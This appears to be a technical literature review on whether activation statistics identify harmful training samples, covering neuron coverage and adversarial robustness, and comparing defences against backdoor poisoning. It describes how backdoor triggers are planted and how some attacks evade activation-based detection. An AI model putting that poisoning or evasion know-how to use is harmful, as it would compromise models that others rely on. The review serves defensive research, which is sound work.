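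*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between clean and mislabelled images earlier in training. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some labels wrong, using eight random starts for each of two noise levels, and followed the same 4,000 training images in every run. From these they took 300 correctly labelled and 300 mislabelled images and treated each image's activations as a point in space. They then connected all points closer than some distance, increased that distance step by step, and recorded when loops of connected points appeared and when they filled in. They used the loops' total lifetime to describe the shape of the point cloud.

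After 10 passes, the two groups did not differ detectably. After 50, the total was 1.29 times as high for the mislabelled images at the lower noise level and 1.37 times as high at the higher one. Measures that ignore the overall size of the activations also showed a difference. By then the network predicted the wrong label for 7 to 11% of the mislabelled images and the original class for 71 to 79%. So the activations differed between the groups before the network had memorised most of the errors.

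This is again a difference between groups, and computing it required knowing which labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues also compared each group with random points with the same spread within each class, and the groups did not differ detectably in loops beyond that baseline. The mislabelled images may simply be more spread out. If so, a distance score might find some of them, but the study did not try to identify individual images.

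The average activation norm indicates roughly what share of a dataset's labels are wrong, but not which ones. Across networks trained with different shares of wrong labels, it explained 93.6% of the variation in that share, averaged over five combinations of data and network.

### Coverage and robustness

The research on coverage started from a different idea, that attacks exploit parts of a network that the training data never used. *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023) traces this idea to the 2017 testing system DeepXplore. If this is right, a network should tend to be more robust when its test set uses more of it, and also when its training data does.

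The largest early test found little sign of this. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it on the original data plus the successful adversarial examples from one method at a time, which brought the total to 100 networks. For each network, they computed eight coverage criteria on the ordinary test images and measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates a size below which no change to an image can fool the network, and the Lipschitz constant limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input.

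They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test image activates, correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness score (τ between −0.16 and −0.29). Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in 58 to 65% of pairs of networks. The only positive correlation was a weak one on CIFAR-10, between the CLEVER score and strong neuron activation coverage, which counts units whose activation exceeds their training maximum. I wouldn't give this result much weight, because with up to 64 comparisons at the 5% significance level, about three would be significant by chance.

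Retraining changed both coverage and robustness, but networks with larger gains in one did not have larger gains in the other. The only significant correlation was negative. Results for the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite sign to those for the other networks. Dong and colleagues did not report accuracy under PGD.

Later work mostly agrees. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults a test set revealed, and rarely found a significant positive correlation across 210 combinations of model, coverage criterion and test set size. *NCCR* (2025) pointed out that images of the same class tend to activate the same units and that classes differ in coverage, so raising coverage indiscriminately makes little sense. It proposes using the change in coverage to measure robustness instead.

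Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing causation in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. Using four datasets and nine networks, they generated altered images and separated those that increased coverage, by producing new activations, from those that didn't. They then retrained networks on one group or the other. The two sets of retrained networks did not differ significantly in robustness or the other quality measures. However, removing natural images might have a different effect from adding artificial ones, as this experiment did.

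Piat and colleagues trained one set of networks to minimise the usual loss while maximising the coverage of their units. They defined a unit's coverage as −KL(U‖a), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, U is a uniform distribution over a fixed interval and a is the distribution of the unit's activations before the ReLU. Coverage is highest when the activations are spread evenly over the interval. Piat and colleagues also built a coverage attack, which changes test images to increase coverage instead of the loss.

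| Data | Training | No attack | PGD | Coverage attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Ordinary | 95% | 24% | 92% |
| SVHN | With coverage | 95% | 47% | 76% |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 93% | 7% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | With coverage | 92% | 18% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 86% | 91% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 82% | 13% | 81% |
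| CIFAR-10 | With coverage | 81% | 28% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 79% | 71% | 82% |

Training for coverage roughly doubled accuracy under PGD, but adversarial training achieved far higher accuracy. Piat and colleagues saw no clear correlation between coverage and robustness. They attribute the improvement to a general regularising effect, meaning the extra term keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely.

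The last column seems more informative to me. Pushing images towards rarely used activations lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by only one to three points, while PGD made them fail on most images. If unusual activations were enough to cause errors, the coverage attack should have lowered accuracy much more. I would treat this result with caution because the paper states neither ε nor how far the attack raised coverage. One adversarially trained network also did better under PGD (91%) than without an attack (86%), which should not happen if the attack works properly.

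### Why test-time activations don't identify harmful training samples

These findings are compatible. Bai and colleagues compared original and attacked images within one network, while Dong and colleagues compared different networks on ordinary images. An attack can raise activations in every network even if the networks with the widest range of activations are no less robust than the others.

Neither comparison identifies harmful training samples. For example, if PGD raises an image's layer mean from 0.40 to 0.55 and the training images range from 0.20 to 0.80, the new mean is high compared with the original but ordinary for the training set. Bai and colleagues reported averages over many images, so their result doesn't show how many unmodified images have activations as high as those of attacked images.

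Even if a training image produces activations as high as those of PGD images, the reason may be different. PGD changes pixels to increase the loss, which raises the activations as a side effect. A natural image may have high activations because it contains many strong edges and textures. Such images harm robustness only if training on them makes the network more vulnerable to small pixel changes than training without them. Measuring activations in a trained network can't establish this, because its weights don't change with the input image.

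Adversarial training is a counterexample to the simple version of the argument. It trains the network on attacked images, which produce unusually high activations in an ordinary network, but it is the most reliable way to make a network more robust. The attacked images help because they have correct labels and expose the network to the changes it has to withstand. By analogy, some natural samples in the high tail could be among the most useful for robustness.

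Cause and effect can also run in both directions, and the answer may depend on the kind of robustness. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed how selectively units respond to classes. With μ_max as a unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest as its average for the others, they defined selectivity as

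(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

and added a term to the loss that pushed it up or down. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lower selectivity raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. But it made the network weaker against adversarial attacks. When Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks with a technique that improves robustness to corruption, selectivity fell without any term pushing it down. An activation pattern can therefore be a result of robustness as well as a cause, and a pattern that looks harmful under PGD may help against blur and noise.

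### Predictions for the low and high tails

If the findings carried over to natural training samples, they would predict different things about which samples to remove.

| Finding or idea | Low tail | High tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks raise activations (ResNet-18, VGG16, DeiT-III) | Fewer fragile samples | More fragile samples |
| Attacks lower the largest activations (DINOv2, OpenCLIP) | More fragile samples | Fewer fragile samples |
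| Attacks exploit activation ranges unused in training | Removal hurts | Removal hurts |
| Coverage and robustness are largely unrelated | Removal has little effect | Removal has little effect |
| Wrong labels change the direction of activations | No clear excess of wrong labels | No clear excess of wrong labels |

The third row follows from how coverage works. Deleting the samples at either end of a unit's interval narrows the interval and leaves more of the unit's range untrained. On that view, a researcher should keep exactly the samples that would be removed under the hypothesis. The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Piat and colleagues give little reason to expect a large effect in either direction.

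A more direct test would need no retraining. A researcher could run PGD on every training image, record the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, and check within each class whether that ε is smaller for images in the low or high tail. None of these studies did that. A clear correlation would show which samples are fragile, but finding out which ones *make* the network fragile would still require removing them and retraining.

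## Does removing flagged samples work against poisoned data?

The hypothesis is easiest to test on planted backdoors, because researchers know which samples they poisoned and can measure the harm simply. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of test images carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Researchers first carried out the whole procedure of scoring samples by their activations, removing the flagged ones and retraining in this setting, in 2018.

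A typical attacker changes a pixel or a small patch in pictures of, say, aeroplanes, labels the pictures "bird" and adds them to the training set. The network then learns to associate that change with the label "bird".

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors of this kind in CIFAR-10. They added 250 or 500 altered images to the 5,000 genuine ones in the target class, then applied the following method:

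1. Train a network on the poisoned data.
2. For each class separately, take every image's activation vector a(x) from a late layer and subtract the class average ā.
3. Find v, the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each image by ((a(x) − ā) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the 1.5E highest-scoring images from each class, where E is an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and retrain from new random weights.

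An image gets a high score if it lies far out along one particular direction, on either side, regardless of its overall activation level.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Attack success, network never poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 250 | 92.3%, 92.6% | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
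| Bird | 500 | 92.3%, 92.7% | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 92.5%, 92.2% | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 92.7%, 92.7% | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 500 | 92.3%, 92.6% | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Filtering removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in the main comparison. In all 16, the final attack success rate was within 0.8 points of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

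The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes images from all ten. With E = 250, it removes 3,750 images to catch 250 poisoned ones, so at least 3,500 of the removed images are genuine. If the experiments followed the algorithm as written, losing 7% of the genuine images had no visible effect on clean accuracy.

Tran and colleagues did not test random removal as a control, but its likely result is easy to estimate. Deleting 3,750 of the 50,250 images at random would leave about 231 of the 250 poisoned ones, so the backdoor would almost certainly survive.

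Detection was worst where the backdoor was weakest. In the first row of the table, the trigger worked on only 74.2% of images, and the method missed 57 poisoned images. This fits Tran and colleagues' explanation that a network amplifies the trigger in its later layers because the trigger is such a useful clue to the label. The same calculation did not find the poison when run on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where the method removed the most poison on average. A real defender could not have known which layer that was, though the method also worked on many other late layers.

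They also tried the vector norm, one of the level scores, on 5,000 genuine and 500 poisoned images. The two groups' norms differed somewhat but overlapped a great deal, probably because the poison mainly changed the direction of the activation vectors, which the norm doesn't measure. In the bird class, adding the poison moved the average activation vector by 6.2 but increased its length only from 78.75 to 78.86.

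### Why the spectral score works, and when it stops working

Suppose that a share e of the images in a class is poisoned, and that their average activation vector differs from the genuine average by D. The average of the whole class then lies a distance e|D| from the genuine average and (1 − e)|D| from the poisoned one. Variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean, so the gap between the two groups adds

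(1 − e)(e|D|)² + e((1 − e)|D|)² = e(1 − e)|D|²

to the variance along D. Directions at right angles to D gain nothing. If the addition is large enough, D becomes the direction of greatest variance, and step 3 finds it.

Let |D| = 6 and let the variance within each group be 1. With e = 5%, the variance along D rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71, from 1 to about 2.7. With e = 0.5%, it rises only to about 1.2. This smaller increase is hard to see because, in a layer of 64 units that produced only noise with variance 1, the most variable direction among 5,000 images would have a variance of about 1.24 by chance.

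In both cases, each poisoned image lies about six standard deviations from the average of the genuine images, so a defender who knew D could easily pick it out. But at 0.5%, there are too few poisoned images to reveal the direction.

Real classes also vary more in some directions than in others, and the poison has to stand out against this natural variation. In the clean bird class, the variances along the three most variable directions were about 285, 249 and 187. If the published figures come from the runs with 500 poisoned images, e is 500/5,500, or 9.1%, and the shift of 6.2 in the class average implies that |D| is about 68. The formula then gives an increase of about 384 in the variance along D. The largest variance in the class rose by only 188, from 285 to 473, because birds don't naturally vary most along D.

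Tran and colleagues proved a guarantee along these lines. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If |D|² ≥ 6σ²/e, some cut-off along v separates the groups, with less than a fraction e of each group on the wrong side. This requires |D| to be about 11σ at e = 5% and about 35σ at e = 0.5%. They did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the method may well work at smaller distances.

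Natural variation within a class interfered with the method less than it might have. One experiment merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added images of cars with a trigger to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

This score seems unable to detect very small shares of poison. In Souly and colleagues' attack on their largest language model, e was 0.00016%, so |D| would have to be about 790 standard deviations to add even one unit of variance.

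### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from a similar idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A backdoored network classifies a genuine speed limit sign correctly based on the sign's own features. It puts a stop sign with a sticker in the same class because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the trigger, so the two signs' activations should differ.

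They took the activations of the last hidden layer for each class, compressed them to ten numbers per sample and split the samples into two groups with k-means. K-means places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. It produces two groups even when a class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison.

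Chen and colleagues compared three ways to detect poisoning. A poisoned class tends to split unevenly, with nearly all the poison in the smaller group, while the clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. The groups are also usually better separated in poisoned classes. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one group and then have it classify that group. They divided the number of samples in the group that the new network assigned to their given label by the number it assigned to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

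They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs and film reviews. The poisoned digits had a small pattern in the corner and were labelled as the next digit up. The poisoned reviews were positive reviews labelled "negative", with a made-up signature at the end as the trigger. With 10% poison, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the digits into poisoned and genuine, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on the reviews with 10% poison or on the traffic signs with 15% or 33%. With 10% poison or less, the traffic sign network did not learn the backdoor.

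The paper tested relabeling instead of removal. The poisoned digits were given their original labels back, and training continued for 14 passes through those samples, compared with 80 passes through the full data for training from scratch. With 33% poison, the error for each digit fell from 31–35% to 0–1.6%. These errors combine clean and triggered test images, so the paper doesn't report attack success rate and clean accuracy separately.

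### NONE

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, came closest to the hypothesis, because their method, NONE (short for "non-linearity"), flags samples with unusually high values on particular units. They observed that triggers push the input sums of some units above zero, where a ReLU has no effect, so for triggered images these units behave like purely linear ones. The method alternates between ordinary training and three further steps:

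1. Mark a unit as suspect if its sum is positive for at least 95% of the training samples.
2. On each suspect unit, split the samples' values into a lower and a higher group. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the lower group, and remove any sample in the higher group whose value z satisfies |z − μ|/σ ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen cut-off.
3. Give the suspect units new random weights and continue training on the remaining data.

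Step 2 computes a z-score for the high tail. Because μ and σ come from the lower group alone, the poisoned samples can't inflate the standard deviation, which would make them harder to detect. In practice, the researchers reset the 3% of units in each layer that were most often positive.

In 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%. Wang, Zhai and colleagues also ran activation clustering on the same attacks, and it left an average of 45.5%. These are the results for ResNet-18 with one target class:

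| Data | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, NONE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, activation clustering | Attack success, NONE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 100% | 57.4% | 1.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 96.7% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten ImageNet classes) | 89.8% | 86.3% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 0.1% |

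Clustering worked on digits, where Chen and colleagues had developed it, but failed almost completely on two of the three harder datasets. It may be able to do better than this, since researchers with a competing method ran it with its default settings, but the gap is very large.

The usual poison rate was 5%. On CIFAR-10, NONE kept the attack success rate at or below 2.5% for poison rates between 0.5% and 20%. The 0.5% may not be comparable with e in the variance formula. If it is a share of the whole training set, it amounts to 250 poisoned images, all in one class, so e within that class is almost 5%.

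The method failed against large triggers. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, the attack success rate after applying the method was 1.1% with a trigger 3 pixels wide, 32.3% at 15 pixels and 99.8% at 20 pixels.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Wang, Zhai and colleagues also tested natural backdoors. These arise when a pattern in clean training data is so strongly correlated with one class that a network treats the pattern as sufficient evidence for that class. An attacker who works out the pattern from the trained network can use it as a trigger. This is the paper's most relevant experiment for the hypothesis because the weakness comes from unpoisoned training data.

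With triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image, NONE lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 34.2% in one network and from 71.9% to 37.5% (31.5% elsewhere in the paper) in VGG16. On TrojAI, a set of artificial traffic signs on real road backgrounds, the rate fell from 72.1% to 56.7% in one network and from 54.3% to 35.0% in another. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points on average. Activation clustering and the other defences tested on CIFAR-10 left the natural backdoors almost as effective as before.

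It is unclear how much of this improvement came from removing samples. The method also resets units and trains further, and either step could weaken a natural backdoor on its own. For planted backdoors, there is some evidence that accurate flagging matters. In an attack that shifts every class to the next one, flagging samples with all units instead of the most suspect 10% raised the attack success rate from 1% to 72%, with the rest of the method unchanged. The researchers report no such test for natural backdoors, and they don't say how many images they removed or compare the results with removing images at random.

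Even when the training data was not poisoned, NONE lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points on average and by more than 4 points for each of the three networks trained on ImageNet-10. That dataset has fewer than 10,000 training images, so a wrong deletion or reset may matter more there.

### Poison that doesn't separate

All three methods work only if the poisoned samples have clearly different activations from the genuine ones. Attackers have since found ways to make these activations more alike, such as weakening the link between the trigger and the label, or altering images that already belong to the target class.

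Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, tested defences against both this kind of attack and the older ones. They used ten pairs of source and target classes from ImageNet and three from GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, with 400 poisoned images per ImageNet pair and 800 per traffic sign pair. Spectral signatures removed between 0 and 174 of the 400 on ImageNet (at most 44%) and between 23 and 215 of the 800 on traffic signs (at most 27%). After retraining, the trigger still worked on 55% to 97% of images on ImageNet and on 76% to 94% on traffic signs. Errors on clean images stayed below 8% on ImageNet and below 5% on traffic signs.

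Part of this failure comes from the cut-off. Wang, Li and colleagues removed the 15% of samples with the highest scores. An ImageNet target class had 800 genuine and 400 poisoned images, so they removed 180, and even a perfect ranking would have caught only 45% of the poison. The original rule removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images, which would have been 600. In the best pair, 174 of the 180 removed images were poisoned, so the ranking was excellent but the cut-off removed too few images. But in the worst pair none were poisoned, and the average was only 101, so the ranking often failed too.

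Activation clustering had trouble finding the poisoned classes. With the lowest recommended cut-off for how well separated a class's two clusters must be, it flagged about half of the poisoned ImageNet classes and almost 40% of the clean ones. With the highest cut-off, it found almost none of the poisoned classes. When told which class to examine, it caught 71% to 83% of the poison across the two datasets but also flagged 7% to 17% of the genuine images.

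PiDAn looks for poisoned samples outside the directions in which a class's activations vary most. It scales every activation vector to length 1, which discards the overall activation level, and subtracts the part that lies along the main directions of variation. It then weights the samples so that the weighted sum of the remainders is as long as possible. Samples whose remainders point the same way get large weights, and these tend to be the poisoned ones. PiDAn caught 95% to 99% of the poisoned images, and after removal and retraining the trigger worked on at most 13% of test images. It also flagged 12% to 13% of the clean traffic-sign images. At a poison rate of 5%, its warning score fell below the usual cut-off, although the attacks were also weaker at that rate.

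Later attacks have also caused problems for newer activation methods. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against four backdoors in CIFAR-10 that leave all labels correct, with 500 poisoned images each. Two of the defences, SPECTRE and FLARE, refine the earlier ideas. SPECTRE first rescales the activations so that natural variation is about equal in every direction, which should make a small displacement easier to see. FLARE combines abnormal activations from all hidden layers.

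| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| *Clean accuracy, all four attacks* | 95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% | 93–95% |

Activation clustering was ineffective against the three Wicked attacks, probably because |D| was small. A slightly altered picture that really belongs to the class shares most of its features with the genuine images, so its activations should differ less. The share of poison can't explain the result, because it was 10% of the target class, about as much as in the easier 2018 experiments.

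FLARE suppressed every attack but left a network that was wrong about half the time. Han and colleagues attribute the errors to the amount of data FLARE discards. Without a control that removes data at random, we can't tell how much of the suppression came from FLARE finding the poison and how much from the network having too little data left to learn the trigger.

An attacker who knows the defence can also design an attack to evade it. Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested NONE against an attacker who controls the training process and makes triggered and ordinary images produce similar activations. The trigger still worked on 68% to 95% of images after NONE, though this attacker is much more powerful than one who can only add samples. Wang, Li and colleagues tried a comparable attack on PiDAn, which still detected the poisoned class. The stronger versions of that attack also badly damaged the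 network's accuracy.

### Cleaning with a few known examples

SAGE itself, from October 2026, gives up the assumption that poison will stand out unaided. It starts from 22 images whose status is known, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It also doesn't use the poisoned network's activations. Han and colleagues trained a separate network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, and they measure the similarity s(x, j) between each training image x and each known image j in that network's output. The estimated probability that x is poisoned is

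ĝ(x) = Σ exp(τ s(x, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ s(x, j)),

where gⱼ is 1 for known poison and 0 for known clean images, and τ determines how much the most similar images dominate. The method removes x if ĝ(x) is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image with similarity 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones gets a probability of 0.95. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is 0.6 instead, the probability is 0.27.

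The method did best against attacks without a trigger, in which the poison makes the network misclassify one particular test image. It found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks' success rate fell from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, the method found only about half of the poison, but attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

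For one of these attacks, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%, a suspiciously large loss for removing under 2% of the data. A rival method removed only 205 to 242 of the 50,000 images in the same setting and also ended at about 90%, so the loss probably comes more from how the networks were retrained than from the missing images.

The two known poisoned images may be the hardest part to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. SAGE also relies on the rest of the poison resembling the known examples, and Han and colleagues have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately varies the poison. When the known clean images did not cover the classes evenly, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 images.

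*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) flags samples with both methods from 2018, spectral scores and clustering, but does not delete them. It is designed for federated learning, where many participants train a shared network without showing each other their data. Each participant's software flags samples and trains a small generator to imitate them. After training, a central server uses the combined generators to produce imitations and trains the shared network to give every class the same probability on them, while preserving its answers on a small set of clean images. With up to 40% of participants malicious, this lowered attack success to as little as 3.88% and kept clean accuracy above 91%.

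Deleting the same flagged samples would probably be a bad idea, because a participant with clean data could lose 30% or more of it. The clustering step always flags the smaller of the two groups, even in clean classes, and in the clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, the smaller group held at least 30% of the samples.

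## Does removing samples from ordinary data improve robustness?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which samples are harmful, but with ordinary data they don't know which samples are harmful or whether any are. No published study appears to have ranked unpoisoned samples by activation level, removed the low or high tail, retrained, and reported both clean and robust accuracy. The test of NONE on natural backdoors came close, but NONE also resets units.

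The remaining evidence is indirect. A few studies score ordinary samples by their activations but don't test the retrained model against attacks. Several others test against attacks but rank samples by confidence, loss or how often the network gets them wrong.

### Activation scores on ordinary data

*Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) follows most of the procedure. It scores each sample by how much of an outlier its embedding is, where the embedding is the list of activations that a pretrained network produces for the sample. The researchers removed flagged samples, trained a classifier made of decision trees on the remaining embeddings, and measured macro-F1, an average over classes that penalises both missed and false detections.

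Removing only the samples flagged with high confidence raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.7 points across regions. Removing every flagged sample lowered it by 1.1 points, the worst result of all the treatments. According to the paper, this was because the full list included difficult samples near class boundaries, some of which had correct labels. Filtering by the same score therefore helped or hurt depending on the cut-off. These results measure ordinary accuracy, with no attack involved.

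A baseline in *Support or Magnitude?* (2026) is closer to a level score. It ranks instruction-tuning examples for a language model by how often they activate the model's units, and selects 30,000 of them. But it is meant to choose useful training data, not to remove data that makes the model fragile.

The closest case that concerns robustness comes from O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They score each image by its logit for a class, which is the last layer's output before the network converts it into a probability. The logit is an activation, but of an output unit rather than a hidden one. They keep the images whose logit is close to zero and discard those with high or low logits.

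This choice is meant to expose shortcuts. In one experiment, O'Mahony and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures of squares, ovals and hearts, where squares tended to appear on the left. The six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Among six random images with a logit near zero, three were other shapes on the left, which showed that the network had partly learned to recognise squares by their position.

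They then built a method called MID (Modifying with Intercept Data) and tried it on two collections of photographs. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show a land bird on land or a water bird on water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and only 1% of the training images show blonde men. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, keep only the images with a logit near zero.
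3. Ask a model that answers questions about pictures to check the labels, and drop the images where it disagrees.
4. Group the remaining images with k-means according to their activations in the second-to-last layer. A person looks at a few images from each group to see what they have in common.
5. Retrain the last layer alone on a balanced selection from these groups.

On CelebA, step 4 produced one group with hair between brown and blonde, one with poor lighting and other oddities, and one of blonde people with masculine features, which exposed the shortcut.

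| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| GEORGE (groups all images, not only those near zero) | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| MID | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| DFR (uses known groups) | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 85.4% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 19 points on Waterbirds and 38 on CelebA, while mean accuracy fell by 0.8 and 4.5 points. MID came close to or beat a method that is given the group of every training image. It's unclear how much the choice of activation range contributed, because the label check, the human inspection and the balancing could all have helped, and the main results don't include a comparison with a network whose last layer was retrained on randomly chosen images.

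O'Mahony and colleagues retrain a network on images it classifies with low confidence (those with a logit near zero) to make it robust to a change in the mix of groups. The studies of adversarial robustness below remove such images instead, and this difference also complicates the hypothesis.

### Removing images the network is unsure about

The 2018 study of outliers by Liu and colleagues scored each image by confidence, the probability that a network gives to the correct class. For MNIST, they computed this score in two ways. The first used a network trained on computer fonts, with 71,400 images made by rotating and resizing 340 fonts, so a digit got a low score if it looked unlike a printed one. The second used a network trained on the same images that it scored. For SVHN, they used only the second.

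A trained network assigns very high confidence to nearly every MNIST digit, so the cut-offs had to be very high too. Even with a required confidence of 0.9999999, 24,678 of the 60,000 images remained. A network retrained on those images classified over 92.6% of test images correctly after five steps of an iterative gradient attack related to PGD. With the font-based score and a cut-off of 0.9999, 30,618 images remained and accuracy under the attack was 82.8%. Higher cut-offs made the networks more robust, and clean accuracy stayed above 95%, compared with 99.3% for the full training set. A second attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, also had to make larger changes.

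The cost is clearer on SVHN:

| Confidence cut-off | Training images left | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40,556 | 94.26% |
| 0.7 | 39,330 | 93.68% |
| 0.9 | 38,153 | 92.74% |
| 0.99 | 34,408 | 91.30% |
| 0.999 | 28,420 | 89.41% |

Removing the least certain 3% of images cost 0.6 points, and removing 30% cost almost five.

Five-step attacks are short, and the networks look less robust under longer ones. Liu and colleagues also ran longer attacks against their detector, which rejects images on which the original and retrained networks disagree. The retrained network correctly classified 99.8% of the attacked MNIST digits that the detector let through after five steps, but only 1.7% after 15 steps. The detector let through under 4% of the attacked images at 15 steps, and those may have been unusually effective, but the drop is still a reason for caution about the five-step results.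 The study also had no control in which samples were removed at random.

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* does have this control. Its score, learning stability, is the share of passes through the data in which the network classifies an image correctly while under attack:

s(x) = (passes in which the attacked x is classified correctly) / (all passes)

The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times and averaged the rankings. Different random starts, training methods and network designs produced similar rankings, so the score seems to reflect the images more than any one network. Images with low scores often look ambiguous to people, and smaller changes tend to make the network misclassify them. The score therefore identifies fragile images, but nobody has yet shown that activation level does.

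The researchers then removed images, either in order of this score or at random, and repeated the adversarial training from scratch. They tested each network with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Removing random images quickly lowered robust accuracy, but removing the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet lowered it by less than about one point. This is good evidence that a large part of each dataset adds little to robustness under this kind of training.

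The evidence that these images do harm is weaker. The table gives the full results for removing the lowest-scoring 20% of CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and its attacked version.

| Training method and ε | Clean accuracy, all data | Clean accuracy, 20% removed | Robust accuracy, all data | Robust accuracy, 20% removed |
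| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

The smallest gain in robust accuracy was 0.12 points, or 12 test images out of 10,000. With TRADES, the gains were 1.2 and 1.5 points, but clean accuracy fell by at least three points. In five repeated runs, the result also depended on the attack. Under PGD, the network trained on all the data looked about two points more robust than the one trained without the lowest-scoring 20%. Under AutoAttack, this advantage disappeared or reversed, so testing only with PGD could have led to the conclusion that removing samples reduces robustness.

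The gain from removing the images shrank as the networks got deeper, and removing them made the large WRN-34-10 less robust. The images may therefore be harmful only to networks too small to fit them without getting worse at something else. Larger values of ε increased the gain, which fits this explanation, since resisting larger changes also requires more capacity.

The paper's explanation is that an attack can turn an already ambiguous image into a plausible picture of another class, and adversarial training then forces the network to give that picture its original label. To test this, the researchers trained an already trained network further on attacks that mostly steered images towards one class, such as "aeroplane". Accuracy on real aeroplanes was significantly lower than when the attacks aimed at another class, while accuracy on the other classes was about the same in both cases. The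 difference was small when they used only images with high learning stability.

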